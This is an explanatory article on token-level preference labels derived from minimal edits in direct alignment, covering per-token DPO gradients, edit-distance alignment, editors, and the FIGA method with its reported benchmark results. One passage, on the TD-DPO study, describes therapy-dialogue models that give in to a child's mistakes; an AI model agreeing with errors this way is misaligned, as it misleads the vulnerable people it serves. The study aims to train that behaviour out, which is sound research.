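# Token-level preference labels from minimal edits and corrections in direct alignment

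## What is a token-level preference label?

A token-level preference label marks a single token, one of the short pieces of text that make up a language model's response, as one to encourage, discourage or ignore during training. Most preference training instead uses whole-response labels, which record that one complete response is better than another but not where the difference lies. Token-level labels can come from corrections. When a person or a model revises a faulty response and changes only what needs changing, the deleted and added words indicate what was wrong and how it was fixed. Much of the work on such labels belongs to direct alignment, which trains the model on the labels themselves, without a reinforcement learning loop in which the model writes responses, receives scores and adjusts.

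### From tokens to preference pairs

A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. From a prompt and the text produced so far, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next; the system draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product over its tokens, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

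$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before it, and $\pi$ the model. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token.

After pretraining a model on a large body of text, developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning. They collect good responses and train the model to make each token in them more probable given the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as a per-token update. Training treats every token in these responses as good, and the data contains no examples of what to avoid.

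A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt. An annotator, or now often a strong language model, picks the better one. The better response is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. A pair can also come from a revision. Suppose a model answers a question about the first Moon landing with "Apollo 11 landed in July 1968, as everyone knows, and Neil Armstrong commanded it," and a reviser changes this to "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, and Neil Armstrong commanded it." The revised sentence is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one. The two form a minimally edited pair because the reviser left the rest alone.

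Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from such comparisons in two stages. First, developers train a reward model, a network that maps a prompt and a response to one number, to score chosen responses above rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry model usually links these scores to judgements, giving the probability that people prefer response A to response B as $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. In the second stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the language model towards higher scores in small, capped steps, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

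### The DPO loss, token by token

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has a solution in closed form. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rearranging that solution expresses the reward through probabilities alone: it equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two responses to one prompt compete, the extra term cancels. Substituting what remains into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss on the language model itself, which training averages over all pairs:

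$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,\bigl(R(y_w)-R(y_l)\bigr),\qquad R(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected response is $y_l$. $R(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response $y$. The model under training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, which has usually had supervised fine-tuning. The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved probability towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The positive constant $\beta$ is the same one that weights the penalty for drifting from the reference model in RLHF. When $\beta$ is large, a small gap between the log-ratios already makes the loss low, so training tends to keep the model close to where it started.

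Each log-ratio in the margin is itself a sum over tokens:

$$R(y)=\sum_{t}a_t,\qquad a_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* that this form multiplies every $a_t$ by the same $\beta$. Gradient descent on the loss therefore pushes up the log-probability of each token in the chosen response with coefficient $\beta\sigma(-m)$, and pushes down the log-probability of each token in the rejected response with the same coefficient. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the same for the whole pair and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. At the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so $m=0$ and the coefficient is $\beta/2$ for every token. In the original Apollo sentence, "1968" and "Armstrong" are both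 pushed down with coefficient $\beta/2$, although only one of them is wrong.

Tokens with equal coefficients can have unequal effects, as Saini and colleagues also caution, because the gradient of a token's log-probability depends on the text before it and on parameters that all tokens share. The words "Apollo 11 landed" open both versions and follow the same prompt, so their upward and downward pushes cancel. The name "Neil" comes after the first edit, so it follows different text in the two versions and its pushes need not cancel.

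DPO is the best-known method of direct alignment and is still widely used. Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his book that DPO and its variants perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use them because they are simple. The training of Olmo 3, an open model family from 2025, included a DPO stage.

### What the finer label adds

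A whole-response label for the Apollo pair records only that the revised sentence is better, which could have several explanations. The annotator may have objected to the wrong year, found "as everyone knows" condescending, wanted the exact day, or preferred the shorter sentence.

A token-level label identifies which tokens the preference applies to. If each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token (real tokenizers divide text less neatly), the original has 17 tokens and the revision has 14. Eleven tokens appear in both. The reviser removed or replaced six of the original tokens and added three new ones.

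| Text | Where it stands | Push under plain DPO | Token-level label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in", "1968", "as everyone knows" and one comma | original only | down | discourage |
| "on", "20", "1969" | revision only | up | encourage |
| "Apollo 11 landed", "July", one comma, "and Neil Armstrong commanded it." | both | up in the revision, down in the original | ignore |

The label still doesn't include the reason for the change. Nothing was wrong with "in July"; the reviser changed the preposition only because "20 July" needs "on". An edit shows where the reviser changed the text, which is usually but not always where the fault was.

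### The credit assignment problem

The Apollo sentences are short, but an ordinary answer may run to hundreds of tokens. A single judgement then applies to all of them, even though most did not affect it. This is an instance of the credit assignment problem, which *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) defines as the question of how to distribute a training signal over the individual decisions that produced it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, call the underlying difficulty a "granularity mismatch", because people state preferences about sequences while the model trains and generates one token at a time.

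PPO and DPO assign credit to tokens differently. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu et al., 2023) describes the usual PPO set-up, in which the last token gets the reward model's score and all earlier tokens get zero. A second network, the value model, then estimates the expected reward at each position, and PPO works backwards from those estimates. DPO has no value model and treats the whole response as a single action. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives examples of rejected responses in which the model copied drug names correctly or formatted data properly. Standard DPO penalises those tokens just as it penalises the errors beside them.

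Saini and colleagues measured how much of a preference dataset consists of tokens that carry little preference information. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of human comparisons, 69 very common token types (function words, punctuation, formatting marks) make up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens that the two responses in a pair share. The researchers then removed tokens from the responses and had an existing reward model rank what was left. Its rankings agreed with the human labels 67.8% of the time on the full text, 51.7% (close to chance) on the common tokens alone, and 61.4% with the common tokens removed. Removing the same number of tokens at random gave 56.7%. The absolute figures mean little because broken text is unusual input for a reward model, but their order supports the idea that a minority of tokens carries the preference information.

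Whole-response labels can still help locate those tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived DPO again with each token as a separate action. At the optimum, $\beta a_t$ then equals the token's own reward plus the change the token makes to future reward. They conclude that DPO can implicitly perform some credit assignment. This plausibly happens through repetition over many pairs. A harmless word appears in both chosen and rejected responses, so the updates to its probability largely cancel, while a typical error appears mostly in rejected responses, so its probability is repeatedly lowered. This process needs a lot of data and works poorly for a mistake that occurs only once, such as a wrong year. A token-level label gives the location within a single pair, though that location may be wrong.

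Early evidence suggests that locating faults within a response helps training. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, a small model even then, to write less toxic text, and compared one toxicity reward per response with a reward after every sentence. They sampled four continuations per prompt, and the worst toxicity score of the four averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. However, the experiment used PPO and rewarded whole sentences, and it relied on a toxicity classifier that could score unfinished text without human help, which is possible for few kinds of fault.

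### Plain pairs, edit weights and guessed weights

Three practices are easy to confuse here, because all of them can involve the same preference pairs and the same DPO loss.

A developer can use a correction as an ordinary preference pair, with the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one, without changing the loss. The two texts may differ in only a couple of words, but the label still applies to the whole response, and the kept tokens have the same coefficient as the edited ones.

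Edit weighting uses software to compare the two versions of a response and gives the edited tokens their own weights. FIGA raises the probability of tokens that a reviser added and lowers the probability of tokens the reviser removed. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) present it in *Beyond Imitation* as the first use of such fine-grained signals without reinforcement learning. *TLCR* (2024) similarly gets token labels from an outside language model's minimal revisions, and uses them to train a reward model that scores each token instead of the whole response.

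Other methods assign token weights without using corrections. *ConfPO* (2025) concentrates training on tokens to which the model gives low probability, and Saini and colleagues drop the most frequent token types from the DPO margin. Both start with whole-response labels and use probability or frequency to guess where the preference lies, whereas an edit records a reviser's decision about that particular sentence.

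Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared all three on the same data in *TD-DPO*. The data was Chinese dialogue for autism therapy, where a model does harm if it agrees with a child's mistake. They had GPT-4.1 make small rewrites that turned a compliant reply into a proper one, or a proper reply into a compliant one, and kept 912 training pairs after an expert checked them. They then trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with plain DPO, ConfPO, and their own method, TD-DPO, which gives more weight to the edited tokens of the rejected response and less to its kept tokens. A human expert judged the replies to 182 test prompts, and the figures are the percentage of replies that did not give in to the child.

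| Training | Llama3-Chinese-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.4 | 64.8 | 57.1 |
| ConfPO (guessed weights) | 72.0 | 70.3 | 69.8 |
| DPO (plain pairs) | 79.7 | 81.3 | 87.9 |
| TD-DPO (edit weights) | 89.0 | 90.7 | 92.9 |

Plain pairs account for most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning, and edit weights add between 5 and 9 points. Lai and colleagues attribute ConfPO's weaker results to an overlap of only about 60% between the tokens it selects and the tokens that express compliance. The smallest gain, on the Qwen model, is nine replies out of 182, and it shrinks to three when DeepSeek-V4 judges the replies. The edits were larger than the word "minimal" suggests, since the replies averaged 13 to 16 characters and the two sides of a training pair were only 37% alike by edit distance.

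## How does a correction become labels on single tokens?

A program that labels thousands of corrections needs a rule for deciding which tokens of the original survive in the revision. Most methods compute the edit distance, the smallest number of operations that turns one token sequence into another, and derive the labels from those operations.

### Edit distance, cell by cell

Levenshtein distance is the usual choice. It allows three operations, each with a cost of one: inserting a token, deleting a token, and substituting one token for another. Keeping a token costs nothing. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ tokens of the original and the first $j$ tokens of the revision. If one side is empty, the distance is the length of the other. In every other case

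$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1 & \text{(delete)}\\ D(i,j-1)+1 & \text{(insert)}\\ D(i-1,j-1)+c & \text{(keep or substitute)}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two tokens are identical and 1 if they differ. Each value depends on only three earlier ones, so a program can fill in a table from the top left corner to the bottom right, a technique called dynamic programming. The table below does this for the phrase "in July 1968" (rows) and its correction, "on 20 July 1969" (columns).

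| | (empty) | on | 20 | July | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| July | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1968 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The bottom right cell gives a distance of 3. To recover the operations, the program walks back from that cell and checks at each step which option produced the value. The last operation substituted "1969" for "1968". Before that, the program kept "July", which added nothing to the distance and leads back to the cell where "in" meets "20". Two routes reach that cell with the same distance. One substitutes "on" for "in" and then inserts "20", and the other inserts "on" and then substitutes "20" for "in". Both mark the same tokens as edited, so this tie doesn't affect the labels.

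When the program aligns the whole sentence, a tie between alignments can affect the labels. The full correction takes seven operations, the three above plus four deletions to remove "as everyone knows" and one comma. The program can also make the correction in seven operations by replacing "in", "July", "1968" and the first comma with "on", "20", "July" and "1969" respectively, then deleting "as everyone knows". In that alignment, "July" is labelled as a fault in the original and an improvement in the revision, although the reviser never changed it.

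One remedy is to count a substitution as two edits, the same as a deletion plus an insertion. The first alignment then has 9 edits and the second 11. The alignment with the fewest edits now always keeps as many tokens as possible. The kept tokens form the longest common subsequence, the longest list of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Some ties remain because the original has two commas and the revision has one, so the program can keep either of the original's commas.

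Lai and colleagues use a different procedure for TD-DPO. They find the longest common substring, which is the longest unbroken run of tokens that appears in both responses, and mark it as kept. They then repeat the search in the pieces to its left and right until the pieces have nothing in common. On the Apollo pair, the first run is ", and Neil Armstrong commanded it.", the second is "Apollo 11 landed" and the third is "July". This gives the sensible alignment, and the commas no longer cause a tie because the second comma is part of the longest run.

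This search is greedy, so an early match can prevent it from keeping other unchanged words. Suppose a reviser moves a four-word phrase from the start of a passage to its end, past seven other words, and changes the middle one of those seven. The six unchanged words form two runs of three, so the moved phrase is the longest common run. The procedure keeps the phrase and marks all seven other words as edited in both texts. Levenshtein alignment would keep the six unchanged words and mark only the phrase and the changed word.

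### What each operation can label

Once the program has the operations, the labels follow from a short table.

| Operation | Label in the original | Label in the revision | Apollo example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | ignore | ignore | "July" |
| Insert | no token to label | encourage | "20" |
| Delete | discourage | no token to label | "as everyone knows" |
| Substitute | discourage | encourage | "1968" to "1969" |

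FIGA follows these rules and can also give a small positive weight to the tokens that the revision keeps. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to a model's failed attempts at hard problems, which a stronger model corrects with the smallest change that works. If the attempt is ABCD and the correction is AXCZ, the method lowers the probabilities of B and D, raises those of X and Z, and leaves A and C out of the comparison.

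Insertions have no tokens in the original and deletions have none in the revision, so a method that trains on only one of the texts loses part of the signal. Training only on the revised Apollo sentence never directly lowers the probability of "as everyone knows". Training only on the original can penalise "in" but provides no example of "20". *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) handles the two texts separately. One part of the method trains on the rewritten solution and uses Levenshtein distance to give replaced and added tokens extra weight. The other part scores the tokens of the original solution without any alignment. Chen and colleagues train a model to rewrite wrong solutions with few changes, run it over the original, and record the probability it gives each original token. They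 subtract 0.5 and clip the result to the range from −0.1 to 0, so only tokens that the rewriting model would probably replace receive a penalty.

Simpler rules skip alignment and mislabel some tokens. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, define the changed tokens as the positions at which the two responses differ. This works when every edit swaps one token for one other, but a single insertion shifts everything after it. In the Apollo pair, the definition taken literally would find only three unchanged tokens ("Apollo 11 landed") instead of eleven. Another rule encourages every token of the revision that appears nowhere in the original. It correctly labels "on", "20" and "1969" but misses any inserted word that the original uses elsewhere. When Guo and colleagues labelled only the revised text, this rule gave an average benchmark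 score of 32.7, against 34.2 with Levenshtein labels.

### Edits that alignment misreads

Neither Levenshtein distance nor the substring search can represent a move, because both keep tokens only in their original order. If the reviser moves a sentence from the end of an answer to the beginning, it becomes a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. The labels then discourage the sentence where it was and encourage it where it is now. This makes sense for the first word or two, since a token's probability depends on the text before it and the reviser objected to the sentence at that point. Position matters much less for later words. "Armstrong" is likely after "Neil" wherever the sentence appears, so most of the labels push nearly the same prediction in opposite directions.

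Paraphrases cause a milder problem. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on revisions, describes an edit that changes "went on to conduct" to "performed". A human reader sees that "went on to" was deleted and "conduct" was replaced with "performed", while a common-subsequence comparison records one long deletion. The survey contrasts that comparison with alignment by meaning, which pairs words such as "simulations" and "experiments". The difference matters little for token labels, because either way the four original words get the discourage label and "performed" gets the encourage label. It matters more for recovering the reason for each change.

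The tokenizer also affects where labels fall. Some tokenizers split "1968" into "196" and "8", and "1969" into "196" and "9". The alignment then keeps "196" and puts the labels on the final digit, where the error is. But if a reviser changes "However, the landing" to "The landing", the program records an unwanted substitution, because most tokenizers give "the" and "The" different tokens. Chinese text has no spaces, and a token may cover several characters, so Lai and colleagues offer the option of finding the edits character by character and then mapping them back to tokens. A token with one changed and one unchanged character must still take a single label.

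An alignment does not distinguish the correction of the year from a change needed only because of another edit, such as "in" to "on". The label on "on" is still useful, because a model writes from left to right and has to produce "on" before the exact date. The discourage label on "in" is harder to defend. The effect can spread in longer chains of reasoning, where correcting a wrong number in the second step of a calculation changes every later step that uses it, even though those steps may have been sound given the wrong number. Chen and colleagues have the rewriting model locate the first wrong step and then rewrite from there. This separates the original mistake from its consequences, but their Levenshtein weights do not use the distinction.

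### Kept tokens in a changed context

A kept token labeled "ignore" has the same probability in both versions only if it comes before the first edit. After that edit, the same word follows different text in each version, so its probability differs. For example, "July" is close to certain after "Apollo 11 landed on 20", but after "Apollo 11 landed in" it competes with "1969", "the" and many others.

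The effect shows up when one splits the difference in log-probability between the revision $y^+$ and the original $y^-$ into parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)}=\sum_{t\in E^+}\log p^+_t-\sum_{t\in E^-}\log p^-_t+\sum_{k\in K}\left(\log p^+_k-\log p^-_k\right)$$

Here $E^+$ contains the edited tokens of the revision, $E^-$ the edited tokens of the original, and $K$ the kept tokens. $p^+$ is a token's probability given the prompt and the revised text before it, and $p^-$ is its probability given the prompt and the original text before it. The terms of the last sum are zero for "Apollo 11 landed" but generally not for the other eight kept tokens. A loss that covers only edited tokens leaves out these nonzero terms.

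The standard rule handles deletions worst. When the reviser removes "as everyone knows", the model should learn to continue with "and" straight after the comma. But "and" is a kept token in the revised text, so the rule ignores it. The loss can then discourage the unwanted phrase but does not directly encourage the correct continuation.

### Who makes the edit

The reviser can be a person, a stronger model, or the model in training.

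Human minimal edits have been used longest in grammar correction. Researchers in that field distinguish minimal-edit correction, which fixes errors and leaves everything else, from fluency correction, which may rewrite a sentence until it sounds native. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) found by accident that human editors miss errors. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model restore normal spacing in sentences that people had already corrected, and it also changed the wording in 6 to 8% of them. They checked samples of these changes by hand and judged 72 to 81% necessary, so the human annotators had left an error in at least 5 or 6% of the sentences. Insertions made up 47 to 61% of the model's changes and deletions only 7 to 13%, which suggests that people overlook missing words more easily than extra ones. In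 a training set for token labels, an overlooked error ends up among the kept tokens.

A stronger model is a cheaper editor, and most of the methods here use one. Xu and colleagues had Claude 2 edit the less preferred response in each existing preference pair and assumed that every edit was an improvement. Guo and colleagues also showed the editor, ChatGPT, a good reference answer, and Chen and colleagues showed Claude 2 the correct solution. Deshmukh and colleagues supplied the correct answer too, and judged success with an automatic check, such as matching the expected result or passing software tests. Such checks exist for mathematics and code but not for tone or tact. Lai and colleagues instead relied on a clinical expert, who discarded about 9% of GPT-4.1's pairs because they broke the rules of the therapy.

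The third arrangement divides the work between a person and the model in training. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators mark the spans they like and dislike and explain why. The base model then rewrites the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. This produces an improvement chain, in which each pair of neighbouring versions becomes a preference pair. Matching tokens between the two versions should be easier than with a fully revised answer, since they differ mainly in one known place. Because the model writes the replacement text itself, the wording is more likely to suit its style than an outside editor's would be.

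### Asking for small changes

Language models tend to change too much when they correct text. Staruch and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which rewards probable next words and therefore fluent prose. Researchers try to limit the changes through the prompt. Guo and colleagues first ask ChatGPT which of four faults a response has (inaccuracy, missing detail, poor structure, or something else such as harmful content). They then use a prompt written for that fault, with an instruction to keep the edit distance from the original as low as possible. The prompt for missing detail also forbids content that appears in neither the response nor the reference. Lai and colleagues allow only "necessary" additions, deletions and modifications, and rule out complete rewrites. One prompt in *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written texts edited by experts, caps changes at 40% of the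 text. Chen and colleagues rely on worked examples in which only a few tokens change.

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested such instructions in grammar correction on six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and one small open model. They compared a plain request to fix all errors with a prompt that asked for minimal, precise edits and banned paraphrase. The stricter prompt raised precision, the share of a model's edits that matched human corrections, but lowered recall, the share of human corrections that the model also made, by 6 to 22 percentage points. For the open model, Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 45% to 56% while recall fell from 47% to 28%.

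Putting many sentences into one prompt had a similar effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time and 51% when it received 120 together. These figures will not carry over directly to corrections of whole answers, because grammar has a fairly fixed list of errors and whole answers do not. But editors of whole answers probably face the same trade-off between changing harmless tokens and leaving faults among the kept ones.

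### How minimal the edits are

In practice, "minimal" edits vary widely in size. Guo and colleagues' revisions are on average 39.38 edit operations away from the original responses, against 75.69 for the reference answers. ChatGPT's output averaged 143 tokens per item, so the revisions altered very roughly a quarter of a response. A reward model gave the originals an average score of −1.07, the revisions 1.78 and the references 3.94. The revisions therefore achieved 57% of the references' gain in score with 52% of the edit operations. Each edit operation in a revision raised the score only slightly more than one in a full replacement, which is less than one would hope if ChatGPT had changed only the parts that mattered.

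Counts of operations grow with the length of the text, so researchers often convert them into a similarity. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) divides the count by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from one. By this measure, the Apollo pair has a token similarity of 59%. Lai and colleagues' training pairs average 37%, but similarity varies with the kind of fault. It is 47% when the original reply confirms a child's factual mistake and 26% when the reply follows the child to another subject, because the editor then has to bring the whole reply back to the topic. The test pairs, which an expert revised by hand to enforce minimal edits, average 49%.

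Similarity can be low even when the editor was careful. When Lai and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the smallest span that made a reply compliant, the span covered 43% of the characters on average. In a reply of about fifteen characters, even the smallest repair replaces much of the text. The instruction to edit minimally still seems to help. Without it, the five preference-training methods they compared did between 1 and 4 percentage points worse, though that is only two to eight of the 182 test replies.

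Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much an edit changes meaning. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a study of automatic code repair, gives the example of changing `a = b` to `a = c`, which replaces only one of three tokens but changes what the statement does. The study therefore uses the number of changed lines instead, which suits programmers but would be far too coarse for token labels.

Deshmukh and colleagues use edit distance as a proxy for how likely the model in training is to write a given correction. Their ideal correction is the correct answer to which the model already gives the highest probability, but finding it is impractical. Since the model was likely to write its own wrong attempt, a correction that keeps most of the attempt's tokens should also be fairly likely. In their experiments with two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, larger edits steadily worsened the tradeoff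 between learning the new problems and keeping old abilities. Their retention score, which measures how well a model still handles other problems from the same benchmark, fell from 0.916 with minimal corrections to 0.744 with reference solutions written without regard to the model's attempt. This is a reason to keep edits small even when the training method ignores which tokens changed.

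## How does FIGA train on edited tokens?

FIGA keeps the form of supervised fine-tuning but weights each token separately, encouraging the tokens that a reviser added and discouraging those the reviser removed. Guo and colleagues published it in November 2023 and tested it on one model, Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Stanford researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions.

### Building the training set

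Guo and colleagues pooled prompts and reference answers from five public collections, some recording human preferences, such as HH-RLHF, and others containing ordinary instructions with good answers, such as OpenOrca. Alpaca-7B answered the prompts, and a publicly available reward model scored both its answer and the reference answer. They kept an item only if Alpaca's answer scored below 1, the reference scored above 3, and the gap between them exceeded 3.5. The first two conditions guarantee a gap of only 2, so the third also removes items with gaps between 2 and 3.5. The filter concentrates training on prompts that the model handles badly and for which a clearly better answer exists.

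For each remaining item, gpt-3.5-turbo picked one of the four faults described in the previous section and then revised Alpaca's answer with as few changes as possible. It used the reference answer as a guide, but the loss does not include that answer. The process produced 17,333 triples of prompt, original response and revision, for about 21 dollars in API fees. Guo and colleagues wanted the training text to stay close to what Alpaca would write, because training on text in a very different style changes many probabilities that have nothing to do with quality.

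### The loss on the Apollo pair

Levenshtein alignment marks the edited tokens in each pair. With $y^+$ for the revision and $y^-$ for the original, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FIGA}}=-\sum_{t}\tilde r_t\log\pi_\theta(y^+_t\mid x,\,y^+_{<t})+\sum_{t}\hat r_t\log\pi_\theta(y^-_t\mid x,\,y^-_{<t})$$

The weight $\tilde r_t$ is $\alpha$ if the reviser inserted or substituted the token and $\gamma$ if the reviser kept it. The weight $\hat r_t$ is $\beta$ if the reviser deleted or replaced the token and 0 otherwise. Guo and colleagues use $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0$. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. With $\alpha=\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, the loss reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the revision.

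In the second sum, FIGA penalises a removed token only if its negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, is below 0.6, meaning the model gives it a probability above about 0.55. The table works through the Apollo pair with invented probabilities. It assumes that the alignment keeps the comma after the year and deletes the one after "knows".

| Token | Label | Probability | $-\log p$ | Share of the loss with the rule | Share without the rule |
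|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "on" | encourage | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| "20" | encourage | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| "1969" | encourage | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| "in" | discourage | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.35 |
| "1968" | discourage | 0.70 | 0.36 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| "as" | discourage | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 | −1.96 |
| "everyone" | discourage | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | −1.15 |
| "knows" | discourage | 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
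| second comma | discourage | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The loss is about 3.2 with the rule and about −0.3 without it. The rule is meant to penalize mistakes that the model makes with confidence, such as "1968". It also happens not to penalize "in", which was never wrong.

The rule works less well on "as everyone knows". The phrase starts at "as", which is too improbable for the rule to penalise. The rule instead penalises "knows" and the comma, which only finish a phrase already begun. Ignoring "as" does little harm if its probability is 0.02, since the model will rarely write it again. But a model that often adds such asides might start them a fifth of the time, and the rule would ignore that too.

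### Why the penalty needs a filter

The second sum is an unlikelihood term, and in this form it has no minimum. As the probability of a removed token approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and so does the loss. Training can therefore always reduce the loss by making an already unlikely token even less likely.

The gradient makes this worse. A language model computes its probabilities from one raw score per vocabulary token, called a logit. For a removed token with probability $p$, gradient descent on $\beta\log p$ pushes the token's logit down with strength $\beta(1-p)$, which is largest for tokens the model hardly ever produces. The more usual unlikelihood term, $-\log(1-p)$, pushes the logit down with strength $p$, so it acts mostly on likely tokens and weakens as they become unlikely. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) used this term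 in a method called SALT. The next table compares the two terms with a weight of 0.5 for both.

| Removed token | Probability | Push from FIGA's $\log p$ | Push from $-\log(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1968" | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| "knows" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| "as" | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Without the filter, FIGA pushes hardest on the token that least needs it. Because all tokens share the model's parameters, thousands of these pushes can also disturb its other predictions.

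DPO and PPO limit their updates in ways that FIGA does not. The DPO coefficient shrinks once the model ranks a pair correctly, and PPO caps each step and penalises drift. Guo and colleagues describe FIGA as a simplified form of PPO, in which the fixed weights 1, −0.5 and 0 replace the value model's estimate of how much each token helped. This simplification reduces the memory needed for training, since PPO keeps three or four models in memory. It also removes the comparison with an earlier version of the model, so the loss doesn't measure how far the model has moved.

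The probability filter partly limits the penalty. A token above the 0.55 threshold has $1-p$ below 0.45, so the push on it never exceeds 0.23, compared with a maximum of 0.5 without the filter. The filter's effect also depends on when FIGA applies it, which the paper does not specify. If FIGA applies it at every training step, the penalty on a token stops once its probability falls below 0.55, and the loss is bounded below. If FIGA applies it only once, before training, the penalty continues however unlikely the token becomes.

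Testing at every step also has a drawback, because the penalty on "1968" would stop while the model still gave that year a probability of about 0.55 after "Apollo 11 landed in July", so it would remain the most likely continuation. Any further improvement would have to come from the encouraged tokens, which follow different text.

FIGA performed much worse without the filter. Guo and colleagues averaged each model's scores on seven measures. Alpaca-7B started at 31.7, and FIGA raised this to 34.9 with the filter but lowered it to 28.1 without it. Without the filter, accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, dropped from 39.2% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they inverted the filter and penalised only the improbable tokens, the average was 29.3. The improbable tokens therefore seem to cause most of the damage, as expected from the gradient.

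### How large the gain is

One of the seven measures is the average reward score on 3,608 held-out prompts. Four others are MMLU; TruthfulQA, which asks questions likely to draw out common misconceptions; CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a neutral one; and WinoGender, which tests how a model interprets sentences with gendered pronouns. For Vicuna and WizardLM, models write free answers and ChatGPT rates them from 1 to 10. Before averaging the seven measures, Guo and colleagues multiply the reward score by ten and subtract the CrowS-Pairs figure from 100.

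| Measure | Alpaca-7B (start) | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO, 17K examples | PPO, 85K examples | DPO | FIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3.96 | 4.56 | 4.06 | 4.54 | 4.23 | 4.62 |
| MMLU | 39.2 | 39.3 | 39.6 | 39.2 | 40.1 | 40.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 33.7 | 22.0 | 30.1 | 36.7 | 34.8 | 42.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs (lower is better) | 61.1 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| WinoGender | 55.6 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 59.6 |
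| Vicuna | 7.9 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| WizardLM | 7.0 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Average | 31.7 | 31.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 34.9 |

Guo and colleagues also compared FIGA with two other methods that avoid reinforcement learning. RRHF trains the model to rank several responses in the right order, and Chain of Hindsight (CoH) fine-tunes on responses that carry a phrase marking them as helpful or unhelpful. The paper reports averages of 31.3 for RRHF and 32.7 for CoH, but averaging the individual scores gives 32.7 for RRHF and 31.3 for CoH. The paper probably swapped the two averages, but FIGA scores higher than both methods either way.

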